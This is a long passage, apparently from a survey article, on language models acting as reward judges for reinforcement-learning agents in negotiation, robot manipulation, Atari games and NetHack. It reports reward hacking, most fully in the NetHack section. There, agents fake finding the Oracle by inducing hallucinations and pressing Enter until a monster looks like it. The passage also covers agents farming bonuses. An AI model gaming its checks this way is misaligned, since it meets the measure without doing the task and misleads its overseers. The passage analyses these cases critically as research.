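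The agents trained on GPT-3's verdicts came within four points of those trained on correct ones. The comparison with the small network also shows why label accuracy can mislead. For the versatile style, the network's labels were about as accurate as GPT-3's, but the agents trained on them did much worse. The network answered "no" 96% of the time. About 70% of the negotiations deserved a "no", so a judge that always answered "no" would be right about 70% of the time, but it would give every episode a reward of 0 and the agent would learn nothing.

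Kwon and colleagues found a similar gap with GPT-2, a far smaller model than GPT-3. Its labels were 15 points less accurate than GPT-3's, but its agents were 49 points less accurate. GPT-2's labels were 24 points more accurate than the network's, yet its agents did slightly worse. The agents' performance evidently depends on which verdicts are wrong as well as how many.

In the negotiations, the verdict replaced the environment reward, so the agent's reward didn't depend on the points it earned. Alice and Bob both get zero points if they fail to agree. The push-over agents always reached an agreement, while the stubborn ones did so only 82% of the time. In one sample negotiation, a stubborn Alice repeats the same proposal, concedes slightly in her last one and ends with zero points. A user who wants a stubborn agent that also reaches agreements would have to say so in the prompt or add the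 points back into the reward.

### What the examples and explanations contributed

For the stubborn style, Kwon and colleagues changed one part of the prompt at a time and measured label accuracy.

| Prompt | Label accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 97% |
| "Stubborn" replaced by a synonym | 91% |
| Different example negotiations | 93% |
| Different explanations, or none | 79% |
| Small network, for comparison | 58% |

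The synonyms included "froward", which few people would use, and the new examples included sets labelled all "yes" or all "no", but neither change did much harm. Changing the explanations had the largest effect, as in the Ultimatum Game, and probably for the same reason. The original explanations give the model the criterion to check, which is whether Alice repeatedly made the same proposal.

The description of the task mattered less. Removing it from the Ultimatum Game prompt raised label accuracy by 8 points with one explained example and lowered it by about 4 with ten unexplained ones. A designer with limited time should probably spend it writing explanations. The small network, which can't use explanations, needed hundreds more labelled negotiations to match GPT-3's accuracy.

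A short program can check any of these four styles, which is how Kwon and colleagues scored the judge. But a designer could use such a program as the reward instead of the language model. Kwon and colleagues also tested the method with ten users, on objectives that no program defined. Each user named a style, such as polite or ambitious, then chose three negotiations from a list of ten, labelled them "yes" or "no" and explained why. The researchers trained one agent with these labels and another with the labels reversed. On a scale from 1 to 5, the users gave the first agent an average of 3.72 for matching their style and the second 1.56.

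The reversed labels are a useful control. Both agents had the same training apart from the content of the verdicts, so the difference between them must come from that content. However, two agents trained in opposite directions should be easy to tell apart. The study didn't include an agent without a style, so it doesn't show how much closer users got to what they wanted than they would have with an ordinary negotiator.

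### Good moves and bad moves

Chu and colleagues' system, Lafite-RL, keeps the environment reward and adds the verdict to it. They tested it on two tasks from RLBench, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks that give a reward only on success. In one, the arm pushes buttons, and in the other it takes an umbrella out of a stand. The positions of the buttons and the umbrella change from episode to episode.

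The judge assesses a single movement, using two prompts. A program writes a caption from the simulator's data, giving the coordinates of the gripper and the objects, and whether the gripper is open, touching anything or holding anything. The first prompt contains this caption and a description of the task. The model must respond only with calls to the function distance(objectA, objectB) for the distances it needs. The program computes these distances so that the model doesn't have to calculate them.

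The second prompt repeats the observation and adds the distances. The model identifies the phase of the task, such as approaching the object, grasping it or lifting it, then judges the movement a "good move" or a "bad move" and explains why. The phase matters because the same movement can be right in one phase and wrong in another. Moving away from the umbrella stand, for example, is a mistake before the gripper holds the umbrella but progress afterwards.

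A parser searches the reply for the two phrases and converts it to a number:

- "good move" gives +1;
- "bad move" gives −1;
- any other reply gives 0.

The program adds this number to the environment reward, so the bonus scale β is 1. A reply that the parser can't read counts as 0, which does little harm because 0 lies halfway between approval and disapproval. Kwon and colleagues had to skip such episodes because 0 was their code for "no".

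To save time, Chu and colleagues queried the model only every fourth step. A training run of 200,000 steps still needed about 50,000 evaluations, each with two prompts. They trained three agents per task with verdicts and three without, and measured success over 100 episodes after training.

| Task | With verdicts | Without verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Push buttons | 70.3% | 41.6% |
| Take umbrella out of stand | 68.7% | 26.1% |

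By the end of training, episodes lasted about 50 steps on average with verdicts and about 80 without. In the button task, the reward fell until about step 12,000 and then rose. This pattern would be expected if the judge called most of an untrained robot's movements bad, but Chu and colleagues don't give the proportion of good and bad verdicts.

### The bonus budget

An episode lasts at most 100 steps, so the agent gets at most 25 verdicts. Before discounting, these add between −25 and +25 to the return, while reaching the goal adds 100.

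An episode that reaches the goal therefore returns at least 75, and one that fails returns at most 25. However wrong the verdicts are, they can't make a failed episode worth more than a successful one. But they can let a less reliable policy match or beat a more reliable one on average return. Suppose one policy always reaches the goal at the last moment, and the judge calls all its movements bad. A second policy reaches the goal only half the time, but the judge calls all its movements good. Both have an average return of 75 (100 − 25 for the first and 50 + 25 for the second), although the first is better at the task.

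The verdicts are a plain bonus, so waiting could also be a problem. Chu and colleagues used a learning algorithm called DreamerV3 with its standard settings. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which introduced the algorithm, sets the discount factor γ to 1 − 1/333, or about 0.997. If the agent could wait forever and get a "good move" every four steps, its return would be

1 + γ⁴ + γ⁸ + … = 1 / (1 − γ⁴) ≈ 84

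This sum is less than the reward of 100 for finishing, so an agent that always receives approval does best to finish at once. With a verdict at every step, the sum would be about 333, and the agent would do best to delay finishing until the time limit. Chu and colleagues spaced out the queries because each one was slow, but the spacing also kept the bonus too small to make delay worthwhile.

However, the margin is small. Without verdicts, the total reward is about 86 for reaching the goal after 50 steps and about 74 after 100. With constant approval, the totals are about 98 and 96, so finishing sooner adds little reward. The shorter episodes suggest that the trained agents did not exploit this, probably because the judge did not approve of hovering.

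### What the robot experiment leaves open

The improvements of 29 and 43 points are large, although each average comes from only three training runs. Their cause is less clear, because the only comparison was with an agent that lacked two other things as well as the verdicts.

An improvement may come simply from rewarding the agent often. A nonzero reward every few steps changes how an agent explores, even if the reward carries no information about the task. In Müller and Kudenko's door-opening experiment, agents shaped by choices that were always wrong still did better than agents without shaping. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that language models can also improve when trained on random rewards, and that two versions of a model trained on the same outputs and the same random rewards had different results. This finding may not carry over to a robot agent that starts from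 nothing, because a language model already has many skills that training can bring out. But it is a good reason to test random verdicts before crediting the judge with an improvement.

For Lafite-RL, such a test would keep the proportions of +1, −1 and 0 but assign them to movements at random. The proportions matter because they affect whether longer or shorter episodes earn more reward. A second test could reverse every verdict, as Kwon and colleagues did with their users' labels. Chu and colleagues describe their agent as robust to the model's mistakes because it also learns from the environment. The bonus budget supports this claim somewhat, but they ran neither test and did not report how often Vicuna's verdicts were right.

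The comparison agent also lacked the objects' coordinates. The robot's policy works from three camera images and the state of the gripper, while the judge's caption contains the objects' exact positions. With the same information and very little computation, a few lines of code could add 1 to the reward whenever the gripper moved closer to the next button and subtract 1 whenever it moved away. Without a comparison against such a reward, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the language model's judgement and how much from the coordinates. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that coordinates may not be available in other environments.

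The experiment also used only one bonus scale, ±1 against a goal reward of 100. We don't know whether ±0.1 would have worked as well, or whether ±5 would have taught the robot to collect favourable verdicts without reaching the goal. The best value may not carry over to another learning algorithm, because DreamerV3 rescales returns according to their recent range. Until the robot first reaches the goal, only the verdicts make returns differ between episodes, so they should have a strong influence at almost any scale. Once the robot succeeds regularly, the goal reward widens the range and the verdicts have less influence. An algorithm without this rescaling may be more sensitive to β.

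Some of the same researchers later stopped querying the model during training. In *LLM-based Interactive Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Werner, Chu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a program before training began, and the program computed a preferred movement at each step. If the robot's own choice was within 20 degrees of the preferred direction, the program approved it. Otherwise, the robot carried out the program's movement. The robot learned by imitation, copying approved and corrected movements, so the results don't transfer directly to reinforcement learning. With at least 20 repetitions per task, it succeeded 93% of the time on average over four tasks. When the program gave only approval and no corrections, the robot never completed a task unless it had first learned from ten demonstrations, and even then it hardly improved on what the demonstrations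 had taught it.

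## Atari games: fixed bonuses from instruction manuals

Werner and colleagues consulted their language model only before training began. Wu, Fan and colleagues (2023) had already done this in *Read and Reap the Rewards* for the Atari games Skiing, Tennis, Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout. Their system, Read and Reward, gets one yes-or-no answer for each type of object in a game. During training, the agent receives the same bonus or penalty every time it touches an object of that type.

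### From the manual to the bonus

The first step shortens the manual, which contains a lot of text that is no use to a player, such as the trademark notice that opens the Ms. Pac-Man manual. RoBERTa-large, a reading model, answers questions by copying passages from the manual. Four of the questions are general: what the objective is, how to succeed, how to score and who the enemies are. A program also uses word frequencies to pick the ten objects that seem most important, and asks what happens when the player hits each one. It joins the answers into a single context and leaves out any question that the model couldn't answer. The copied passages can include irrelevant text. For Skiing, the model copied "Have fun and god bless!" along with the objective, which was to reach the bottom of the hill in the fastest time.

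The second model, the frozen judge, is Macaw, an open question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, which Tafjord and Clark introduced in *General-Purpose Question-Answering with Macaw* (2021). The prompt contains the context and the question "Should you hit a [object] if you want to win?" Macaw often has to infer the answer. For instance, the Skiing manual mentions that the player loses time by hitting a tree, but not that this lowers the reward. Wu and his co-authors found GPT-3 more flexible and better at explaining its answers, but chose Macaw because it was faster and open.

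Macaw can score a fixed set of answers by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in each. These scores depend heavily on the form of the question. When Tafjord and Clark asked for the largest animal in the world and scored three candidates, "whale" got 0.007 and "elephant" 0.005, because other answers such as "blue whale" were also possible. When they also listed the candidates in the question, "whale" got 0.999. Read and Reward scores only "Yes" and "No" and turns the result into a binary verdict.

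During play, a program draws a box around each object and registers a hit whenever another object's box overlaps the agent's. A hit adds 5 to the reward if the verdict was "yes" and subtracts 5 if it was "no". In the earlier notation, β is 5 and y is +1 or −1 at a hit and 0 at all other times.

### One answer per type of object

For a game with ten objects, the judge answers ten questions, however long training lasts, whereas Chu and colleagues needed about 50,000 evaluations for a single training run. Ten answers are also few enough for a person to read and correct before training starts.

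A person could also write the answers, since there are only ten questions. For Tennis, Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout, the researchers marked the positions of objects by hand in about 15 frames, then fitted a linear model to predict these positions from the game's memory. That was probably more work than answering the questions would have been. Using the language model saves little labour on any one game, though the savings could add up over many games if the objects were located automatically.

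A single verdict for each type of object also ignores the situation. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player normally loses a life by touching a ghost, so "no" is the right answer. But after eating an energy pill, the player can eat the ghosts for a short time. Atari's manual for *Ms. Pac-Man* gives 200 points for the first ghost, 400 for the second, 800 for the third and 1,600 for the fourth, compared with 10 for a dot. It advises the player to wait near a pill until the ghosts come close. RoBERTa copied part of this advice into the context, so the judge had some of the relevant information. But the question allows only one answer for ghosts, and with "no" stored, the agent still loses 5 points for touching an edible ghost.

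One remedy would be to treat blue ghosts, which are edible, as a separate type of object. This needs only one more question, but the program that locates the ghosts would also have to recognize their colour, and somebody would have to notice that the distinction matters. *TextAtari* (2025) instead puts a manual summary of at most 300 tokens into the prompt of a language model that plays the game. That model can treat a ghost differently after a pill is eaten, but it has to run throughout the game.

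Read and Reward also gives no bonus for contacts that don't involve the agent. In Breakout, the agent is the paddle, and points come from the ball hitting bricks. A bonus for touching the ball works reasonably well there because the ball has to come off the paddle to reach the bricks. In Tennis, the same bonus rewards each return, whether or not the agent wins the point. Five returns earn a total bonus of 25, which is more than the near-perfect final score of 23.8 that *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* lists for one of the best Atari agents. An agent that learned to prolong rallies could therefore collect more from the bonus than from winning.

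### When the score comes only at the end

Most Atari games give rewards often. To imitate tasks with sparse rewards, Wu and colleagues changed Tennis, Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout so that the agent received its whole score at the end of the game. They trained the agent with A2C, a standard algorithm that learns a policy and an estimate of future returns.

| Game (delayed reward) | A2C alone | A2C with the manual's bonus |
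|---|---|---|
| Tennis | −23 | −5 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 452 | 580 |
| Breakout | 2 | 14 |

The Tennis result is the clearest. A score of −23 means losing almost every point, while −5 is slightly better than the −8.3 of an average human player in *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021), although that figure comes from a different test. The Breakout result is hard to use because another table in the paper that reports it gives the score for A2C with the manual's bonus as −4.5 ± 3.0 instead of 14, and players can't lose points in Breakout.

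The researchers argue that delaying the score does not change the optimization problem. This is true only if later rewards count in full, without discounting. With γ = 0.99, a common choice for Atari, a reward 500 steps away keeps only about 0.7% of its value. Suppose one policy earns 500 points in 500 steps and another 600 points in 600 steps. If the points arrive evenly, the longer game has a slightly higher return. If they all arrive at the end, the shorter game has the higher return, 3.3 compared with 1.4, despite its lower score.

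Unsurprisingly, then, A2C alone learned almost nothing. At the start of a 500-step game, a final score of 580 has a discounted value of 3.8, less than the bonus for a single contact. The agent with bonuses was in effect learning from the verdicts, so the experiment compares the verdicts with almost no signal. Wu and colleagues also note that the bonuses an agent collected rose with its game score. This suggests that the verdicts rewarded useful behaviour, but an agent that survives longer would tend to collect more bonuses and score higher anyway.

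The delay also makes the mistake about edible ghosts more harmful. Eating all four on one pill earns 3,000 points, so the immediate penalties for the four contacts, 20 in total, would hardly matter if the points arrived at once. But if the points arrive when the game ends 500 steps later, their discounted value is about 19.7, and the agent does slightly better to leave the ghosts alone.

We don't know how much this error lowered the agent's score. The agent scored 580 points, less than the 600 a player gets for eating two ghosts on one pill, so it may not have been good enough to hunt ghosts anyway. The error could lower a stronger agent's score more. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), an agent that learned to hunt ghosts scored higher than one that valued them no more than dots.

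### Clipping and the size of the bonus

The second agent in that comparison ignored the difference because its algorithm clipped rewards, cutting each one to between −1 and 1, so a dot and a ghost both counted as 1. Clipping is common in Atari research because scores differ so much between games. Wu and colleagues say clipping makes their method robust to the size of the bonus, so any value between 2 and 50 should give the same behaviour.

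Clipping, though, turns both ±5 and ±50 into ±1. We can therefore learn little from their explanation about how sensitive the agent is to β, which researchers later tuned separately for dense and sparse rewards in NetHack. If the program also clips the delayed score, final scores of 580 and 5,800 both count as 1, and only the verdicts can give the agent a reason to prefer the better game.

The effect of a wrong verdict also depends on whether the program adds the penalty before or after clipping. Under the ordinary reward schedule, the first edible ghost is worth 200 points. If the program adds the penalty before clipping, the total is 200 − 5 = 195, which is clipped to 1, so the wrong verdict has no effect. If it clips the reward and the penalty separately, they become 1 and −1 and cancel out.

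### With the games' ordinary rewards

With the games' usual rewards, the bonus did not improve final scores, but the agents reached them sooner, according to the paper. This is plausible, since the agent already gets points for dots and bricks as it plays, and a judgement that dots are good adds little. The bonus might still help early on, for example by penalizing contact with a ghost before the agent has learned that losing a life means fewer points later.

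It is unclear which reward schedule the reported training speed-ups apply to, because the table's caption and the text discussing it differ on whether the rewards were delayed or ordinary. The improvements in final score were for the delayed versions.

### Skiing from the screen alone

Skiing needed no artificial delay. The player has to get down the hill as fast as possible while passing through gates, each marked by two flags. *Agent57* (2020) describes the reward as arriving only at the end, with a five-second penalty for each missed gate. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* instead describes a small negative reward at every step for elapsed time, with only the gate penalties arriving at the end. In both accounts, an agent that misses the first gate receives the penalty hundreds of steps later.

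This was also the only game in which Read and Reward located objects from the screen without using the game's memory. It did so in three stages:

1. A model called SPACE, trained on 50,000 random observations, drew boxes around objects.
2. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, labelled each box with a keyword from the manual.
3. A tracker followed each box over time and gave it whichever label it had received most often.

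Most boxes were correct, but the errors came when objects were close together, which is when they are hardest to separate and when the program has to decide whether they have touched. SPACE sometimes drew one box around both the skier and a tree. CLIP labelled the box "tree", so the agent received no penalty for hitting it. In another frame, SPACE missed a flag right beside the skier, so the agent got no bonus. Such errors can make the reward wrong even when all the language model's judgements are correct. Wu and colleagues consider Skiing one of the easiest Atari games for object detection, since its objects are distinct and the background is white.

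*OCAtari* (2023) has since provided a better tool for finding the objects in Atari games, and a current vision-language model could process the screen directly, though some errors would remain. *AtariBench* (2026), which tests such models as players, adds a line of text whenever the player loses a life. Without that text, a game of Breakout can stall if the model fails to infer from the empty screen that it must serve a new ball.

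Even with accurate detection, the agent could earn the bonus without passing between the two flags as it should, because the bonus is for touching a flag, which the skier can do from outside the gate. A bonus for being near the flags can also teach the agent to stop there. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), an agent given a hand-written reward based on the horizontal distance to the next two flags learned to stand still between them, and the researchers had to add a reward for speed. Read and Reward could have the same problem if it gave the bonus for every frame in which the skier's bounding box overlapped a flag's.

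Even so, the agent scored 60% better than random play and beat both A2C alone and MuZero, a more complex algorithm that plans ahead, though it remained about 50% behind Agent57. The news site The Decoder reported that the method cut training from 80 billion frames to 13 million and called this 6,000 times faster. But the two agents stopped at very different scores, so this figure doesn't measure how much faster the method reaches a given score.

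Fast learning in Skiing does not require a manual either. The agent in *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* scored −3,697, against −4,203 for Agent57 and −4,337 for an average human, using less than 0.1% of Agent57's computation. It had no language model and did not clip rewards. Its discount factor was about 1 − 1/5,000, so a penalty 500 steps away kept about 90% of its value. With a lower discount factor, an agent may prefer to ski slowly because this postpones the penalties. The researchers chose the discount factor to suit this game and say this makes the comparison with Agent57 unfair. Still, a designer whose agent cannot learn from a delayed reward should check the discount factor and reward clipping before adding a language-model judge.

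### Wikipedia or the publisher's manual

Wu and colleagues also replaced each official manual with the "Gameplay" section of the game's Wikipedia article. For Ms. Pac-Man, this cut the text from two pages to fewer than four lines. RoBERTa answered three of the four general questions by copying the same sentence, about eating pellets and avoiding ghosts, and found no answer to the fourth. It extracted more varied passages from the official manual, including the advice about energy pills.

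The two sources led to identical final scores in all three games with delayed rewards (−5, 580 and 14). The judge gave largely the same verdicts with both, and when every verdict is the same, the agent receives the same rewards. The test therefore supports only the narrow conclusion that a few lines were enough for the judge to sort objects into good and bad. The additional advice in the longer manual could hardly have helped, because a single "yes" or "no" about ghosts cannot convey it.

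A more informative test would be to run the same questions through Macaw without the manual. Its general training may already be enough for it to answer that a skier should avoid trees, in which case the manual adds nothing to that verdict. Another test would be to reverse a rule in the manual, for example by changing it to award points for hitting trees, and see whether Macaw's answers follow the manual or its training.

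## NetHack: binary labels over two billion steps

Read and Reward could collect all its language-model judgements before training because an Atari game has only about ten types of object. NetHack has hundreds of kinds of monster and prints tens of thousands of different messages, too many to list in advance. Zheng and colleagues therefore built ONI (first posted in 2024, published in 2025), which labels messages as the agent encounters them. ONI can turn the language model's answers into binary, probabilistic or ranked rewards, so the three can be compared in the same game.

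In NetHack, the player explores a dungeon of around 50 levels, fights monsters, collects equipment and tries to bring back an amulet from the bottom. The game generates a new dungeon for each playthrough, death is permanent, and a win takes tens to hundreds of thousands of steps. On 10 to 20% of screens, a message describes what has just happened, such as "You kill the newt!" or "The door opens."

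ONI uses these messages as captions. The judge's input doesn't include the map or the character's health, so it gives "You descend the stairs" the same label whether the character is strong or nearly dead. The agent is a small network whose input does include the map and the character's statistics, and it has to learn how those two situations differ by playing. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) instead trains the language model itself as the player, so a program has to describe every observation in words, whereas ONI's judge only receives short messages.

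### Motif: comparisons collected in advance

ONI builds on an earlier system whose judge compared messages instead of labelling them. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, trained their NetHack agents in three phases:

1. They recorded games played by ordinary agents at different stages of learning and sampled 500,000 pairs of observations. A frozen judge, Llama 2 70B, read the two messages in each pair and picked the one that suggested more progress, or neither.
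2. A small network learned to give each message a score that agreed with these choices.
3. A new agent played the game with the score as its bonus.

An agent trained on this bonus alone reached a higher game score than an agent trained on the game score. The game gives points for reaching new levels and picking up gold, so the agent trained on the score hurried downwards and met monsters it was too weak to fight. The agent trained on the bonus killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. Agents trained on both rewards did best.

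Killing the pet that accompanies the player earns points. Agents trained on the game score killed it 99.4% of the time, compared with 33.4% for agents trained on the judge's preferences.

Klissarov and colleagues also ran a kind of control that the Lafite-RL robot experiment lacked, in which they gave every message a value of 1 without consulting the judge. The resulting agent was not competitive with Motif, so frequent rewards alone don't explain Motif's results, and the judge's preferences must have mattered too.

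The main drawback is the reliance on recorded games, which came from agents trained for a billion steps on the game score. A designer whose task has only a sparse reward has no such score, and may not be able to collect varied games without one. Labelling the pairs can also take several days of GPU time before the new agent starts to learn.

### The hallucinated Oracle

The hardest task in the Motif experiments was to find the Oracle, a character who lives somewhere between the fifth and ninth levels. The agent gets a reward of 50 for standing next to the Oracle and nothing otherwise. Motif's agents succeeded in about 30% of episodes, while agents without the judge's bonus made no meaningful progress. But when Klissarov and colleagues watched what the successful agents did, they found that these agents almost never left the first level. Instead, the agents had learned to

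1. survive for thousands of steps until a monster called a yellow mold appeared, and kill it;
2. eat its corpse, which causes hallucinations that make monsters look like other characters;
3. stand next to another monster without attacking it;
4. wait until this monster looked like the Oracle.

The program that gives the reward only checks whether the Oracle's symbol is next to the agent, so it counted the task as complete.

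A reader of D'Oro's post *wireheading and misalignment by composition on nethack* doubted that the last step could work so often. NetHack has about 385 kinds of monster, so the agent would need about 137 turns next to a monster for a 30% chance of seeing the Oracle, and the monster would probably kill it first. One of Motif's lead authors investigated and found that the agent was pressing Enter. This changes the monster's apparent identity without using any game time, so the agent can keep pressing until the Oracle appears, and the monster can't attack.

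The false positive here came from the environment reward. The language model only compared messages and didn't suggest the trick. Agents trained on the environment reward alone never found it, presumably because they lacked the skills to carry it out. Agents that also received the judge's bonus learned those skills. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards lead to acceptable behaviour separately but not when added together. The bonus may also have encouraged the trick more directly, because the messages with the highest scores include questions about whether to eat a corpse.

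Potential-based shaping would not have prevented this, because the environment itself gives the full reward for a hallucinated Oracle. The direct remedy is to correct the check. When Klissarov and colleagues required that the agent not be hallucinating, Motif's agents still found the Oracle, though less often.

A change in the prompt also removed the trick. The new version had nearly the same meaning, but it asked for a summary instead of an analysis, called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions" and asked the judge to comment on its uncertainty. Agents trained on these preferences went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. A designer could not have told from reading the two prompts which one would lead to hallucination. The same change made no significant difference on the task of maximizing the game score, probably because many styles of play earn points and small changes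 in the judge's preferences matter less.

### Labelling messages during play

ONI needs no recorded games. One machine runs 480 copies of NetHack at once, and another runs the judge, Llama 3.1 8B. When the agent sees an unlabelled message, a program adds it to a queue. The judge labels the newest message first, and the program stores each label in a table. This order keeps the labels relevant to what the agent is currently doing, but older messages may wait a long time.

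The game keeps running while the judge labels messages, so it keeps 80 to 95% of its normal speed. Labelling each of the two billion steps separately would take the judge more than five years. ONI labels at most about one in 2,500. This small share is less of a problem because most steps have no message, and ONI reuses a stored label every time the same message appears.

### Three rewards

The simplest of the three methods is **retrieval**, which looks up the message in the table of binary labels:

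y = the stored label, if the message has one
y = 0, otherwise

A helpful message earns nothing until the judge has labelled it, after which it earns the full bonus.

**Classification** uses the stored labels to train a distilled reward model. This network reads a message and estimates the probability p that the judge would call it helpful. The program then compares p with a threshold η, which Zheng and colleagues set to 0.5:

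y = 1, if p > η
y = 0, otherwise

If the language model has labelled killing a newt and killing a jackal "yes", the network can predict "yes" for killing a gecko before the language model has labelled it.

**Ranking** follows Motif. The judge compares two messages, and a network learns a score s for each, using the same formula that Lin and colleagues applied to consecutive states. When the judge has no preference, training treats the answer as half a vote for each message. The program then expresses each score as a number of standard deviations from the average:

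z = (s − μ) / d

Here μ is the running mean of the scores and d is their standard deviation. The reward is y = z if z is above a threshold ν, and 0 otherwise. Zheng and colleagues set ν to 0, so messages with below-average scores get no reward.

*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of methods for breaking long tasks into parts, argues that comparisons can produce finer-grained rewards. With ranking, for example, an agent can earn a larger reward for finding a rare artifact than for finding a few coins.

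| Method | Judge's answer | β for sparse tasks | β for game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Helpful or not | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Classification | Helpful or not | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Ranking | Which of two messages is better, if either | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The values of β aren't directly comparable between methods. With ranking, a message two standard deviations above average earns 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, a quarter of what any approved message earns with classification in a sparse task.

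### A strict prompt

The prompt for the binary labels states a preference for agents that maximize the game score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs. Three of its four worked examples are labelled FOO (favourable): killing a goblin and gaining a level, hearing someone count money, and picking up five gold pieces. The fourth, "That door is closed", is labelled BAR (unfavourable).

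The prompt also explains that a message counts as helpful if it means the agent is closer to solving the game, whether or not it gives a player useful information. Without this explanation, the model might label "That door is closed" as helpful because it is useful to know.

The instruction to label even lukewarm messages BAR should reduce false positives but increase false negatives. In a game with many kinds of helpful message, a false negative, which removes one bonus among many, probably does less harm than a false positive, which gives the agent a reason to seek out a useless event. Zheng and colleagues didn't report how often the labels were right, so we don't know how strict the judge was in practice.

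### What repetition earns

Hearing someone count money suggests that there is gold nearby, but an agent might collect that bonus repeatedly by staying within earshot. To prevent this, both Motif and ONI divide the bonus by N³, where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode:

r' = r + βy / N³

The first occurrence of an approved message pays β, the second β/8, the third β/27 and the tenth β/1,000. Even if the message recurred forever, the total before discounting would be only

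β × (1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + 1/64 + …) ≈ 1.2β

By comparison, a plain bonus at every step is worth 100β with γ = 0.99.

N counts messages with exactly the same wording. Killing a newt and killing a jackal produce different messages, as do picking up four gold pieces and picking up five, so the agent gets the full bonus the first time it does each. The agent has to cause new messages to keep getting large bonuses, which encourages it to explore. But the bonus shrinks for useful actions as well as useless ones, so killing a tenth newt in a game brings almost no bonus.

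The discount seems to be essential. When Klissarov and colleagues removed it from Motif, the agents did not learn to raise their game score. The judge's labels favoured interacting with armour and weapons. This helps a human player, but the agent's available actions did not let it use these items, and it kept seeking them in an endless loop. Zheng and colleagues removed the discount from a different bonus, based on word similarity, and success fell to zero on all three sparse-reward tasks they tried. They did not repeat this test with the judge's labels.

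### The bonus compared with the goal

The reward for finding the Oracle is 50, but ONI multiplies it by 10 before training, so the agent receives 500. With classification, β is 0.4, so the agent would need 1,250 different approved messages to match the Oracle reward, before discounting. Without the scaling, it would need 125.

Discounting changes the comparison when the goal is far away. With γ = 0.999, for example, a reward of 500 that is 5,000 steps away is worth about 3.4, or roughly eight new approved messages, so the agent's behaviour at the start of a game depends mostly on the judge. Once the agent is next to the Oracle, each step of delay reduces the value of the goal reward by 0.5 (0.1% of 500), while a new approved message adds only 0.4. This bonus is therefore below the threshold for never finishing, because the agent does better to finish even if it could get a new approved message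 at every step.

### Results on four tasks

Zheng and colleagues tested ONI on the game score, a dense reward, and on three sparse-reward tasks: reaching the staircase on the third level, reaching the staircase on the fourth level, and finding the Oracle. They ran each method five times.

With the environment reward alone, the agent did reasonably well on the game score and failed completely on the sparse tasks. All three versions of ONI did significantly better on the sparse tasks. Classification matched Motif on everything except the Oracle, and it didn't need the recorded games or the extra billion steps used to produce them. It was also slightly but consistently better than retrieval. Zheng and colleagues suggest that retrieval did so well because many helpful messages recur early in the game, such as "You find a hidden passage".

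Zheng and colleagues kept the original Oracle task and acknowledged that agents can exploit it, but they didn't report whether their agents found the real Oracle or hallucinated one. Motif's higher success rate on this task may therefore not mean that its agents explored better. The staircase tasks have no known flaw of this kind.

It is unclear how much the language model's judgements contribute, because a method without them, ELLM-BoW, matched ONI and Motif or came close on all four tasks. ELLM-BoW represents each word as a list of numbers and adds up these lists, once for the game message and once for a sentence stating the goal. The bonus is the similarity between the two sums, divided by N³ as in ONI.

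For these tasks, a designer could get most of the benefit by rewarding messages that use words related to killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs. But someone has to name those activities first, or the word-similarity method has nothing useful to compare messages with. Motif still worked well when Klissarov and colleagues gave the judge no hints about good play, because the judge could infer from its knowledge of NetHack what a player should aim for. Adding one sentence of hints improved the game score significantly.

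### Binary, probabilistic and ranked rewards

Classification normally converts the probability p to 0 or 1. Zheng and colleagues also used p itself as the reward and tried thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7. These variants performed similarly on all four tasks. When they trained agents without any environment reward, a threshold of 0.5 was slightly better.

They think this is because p ended up close to 0 or 1 for most messages, so the threshold changes little. Each message has only one stored label, so the network is never trained on conflicting answers about the same message. The experiment is also a limited test of graded rewards, because p measures how likely the judge is to approve, not how valuable the event is, and could be the same for five gold pieces as for five hundred.

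Ranking is a better test, since its scores can reflect how much more one event matters than another, but it brought no significant improvement over classification. Zheng and colleagues reached the same conclusion in another version of the paper, which lists a threshold ν of 1.96. That threshold would keep only the top 2.5% of scores if the scores were normally distributed.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that ranking didn't help because all four tasks take place very early in NetHack, where the agent sees only a small fraction of the possible messages. Most approved events at that stage have modest value, such as killing a newt, finding a hidden passage or picking up a few coins, so treating them alike does little harm. Later, an agent might have to choose between a handful of gold and a rare artifact, and a binary label can't show which is better. They expect ranking to have more of an advantage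 when messages are more varied, but they haven't tested this.

Ranking was also more sensitive to which messages were shown to the judge. The binary methods label each message only once. When Zheng and colleagues stored each message once for ranking and drew pairs at random, the agent failed to learn. They had to keep every repetition, so that common messages appeared in more pairs.

Their explanation involves the blank message, which is by far the most common. Pairs are drawn from a list of about 70,000 different messages, and the blank one is no more likely to be picked than any other. Only about 11 of 400,000 comparisons would include it, so the network may score it badly. Because of the division by N³, a wrong score for the blank message can't directly give the agent much reward. The harm may instead come through the running mean μ. The blank message accounts for most of the agent's experience,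 so if its score is much too high, μ rises and helpful messages can fall below the threshold.

### Bonus scale, judge size and number of labels

Zheng and colleagues compared two values of β for each binary method, 0.1 and 0.5 for retrieval and 0.1 and 0.4 for classification. The larger value worked better on the sparse tasks, and the smaller one worked better on the game score.

A large bonus for approved messages could plausibly compete with the game score. On the game-score task, ONI multiplies the environment reward by 0.1, so an agent that scores 2,000 points receives 200. If it also sees 500 different approved messages, the bonus adds 50 with β = 0.1 but 200 with β = 0.4, as much as the score it is supposed to support. In a sparse task, the agent gets no environment reward until it succeeds, so a larger bonus has nothing to compete with before then.

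Ranking appeared less sensitive to β, but this may be partly because the range tested was narrower. The two values tried for ranking, 0.025 and 0.05, differ by a factor of two, while those for the binary methods differ by a factor of four or five.

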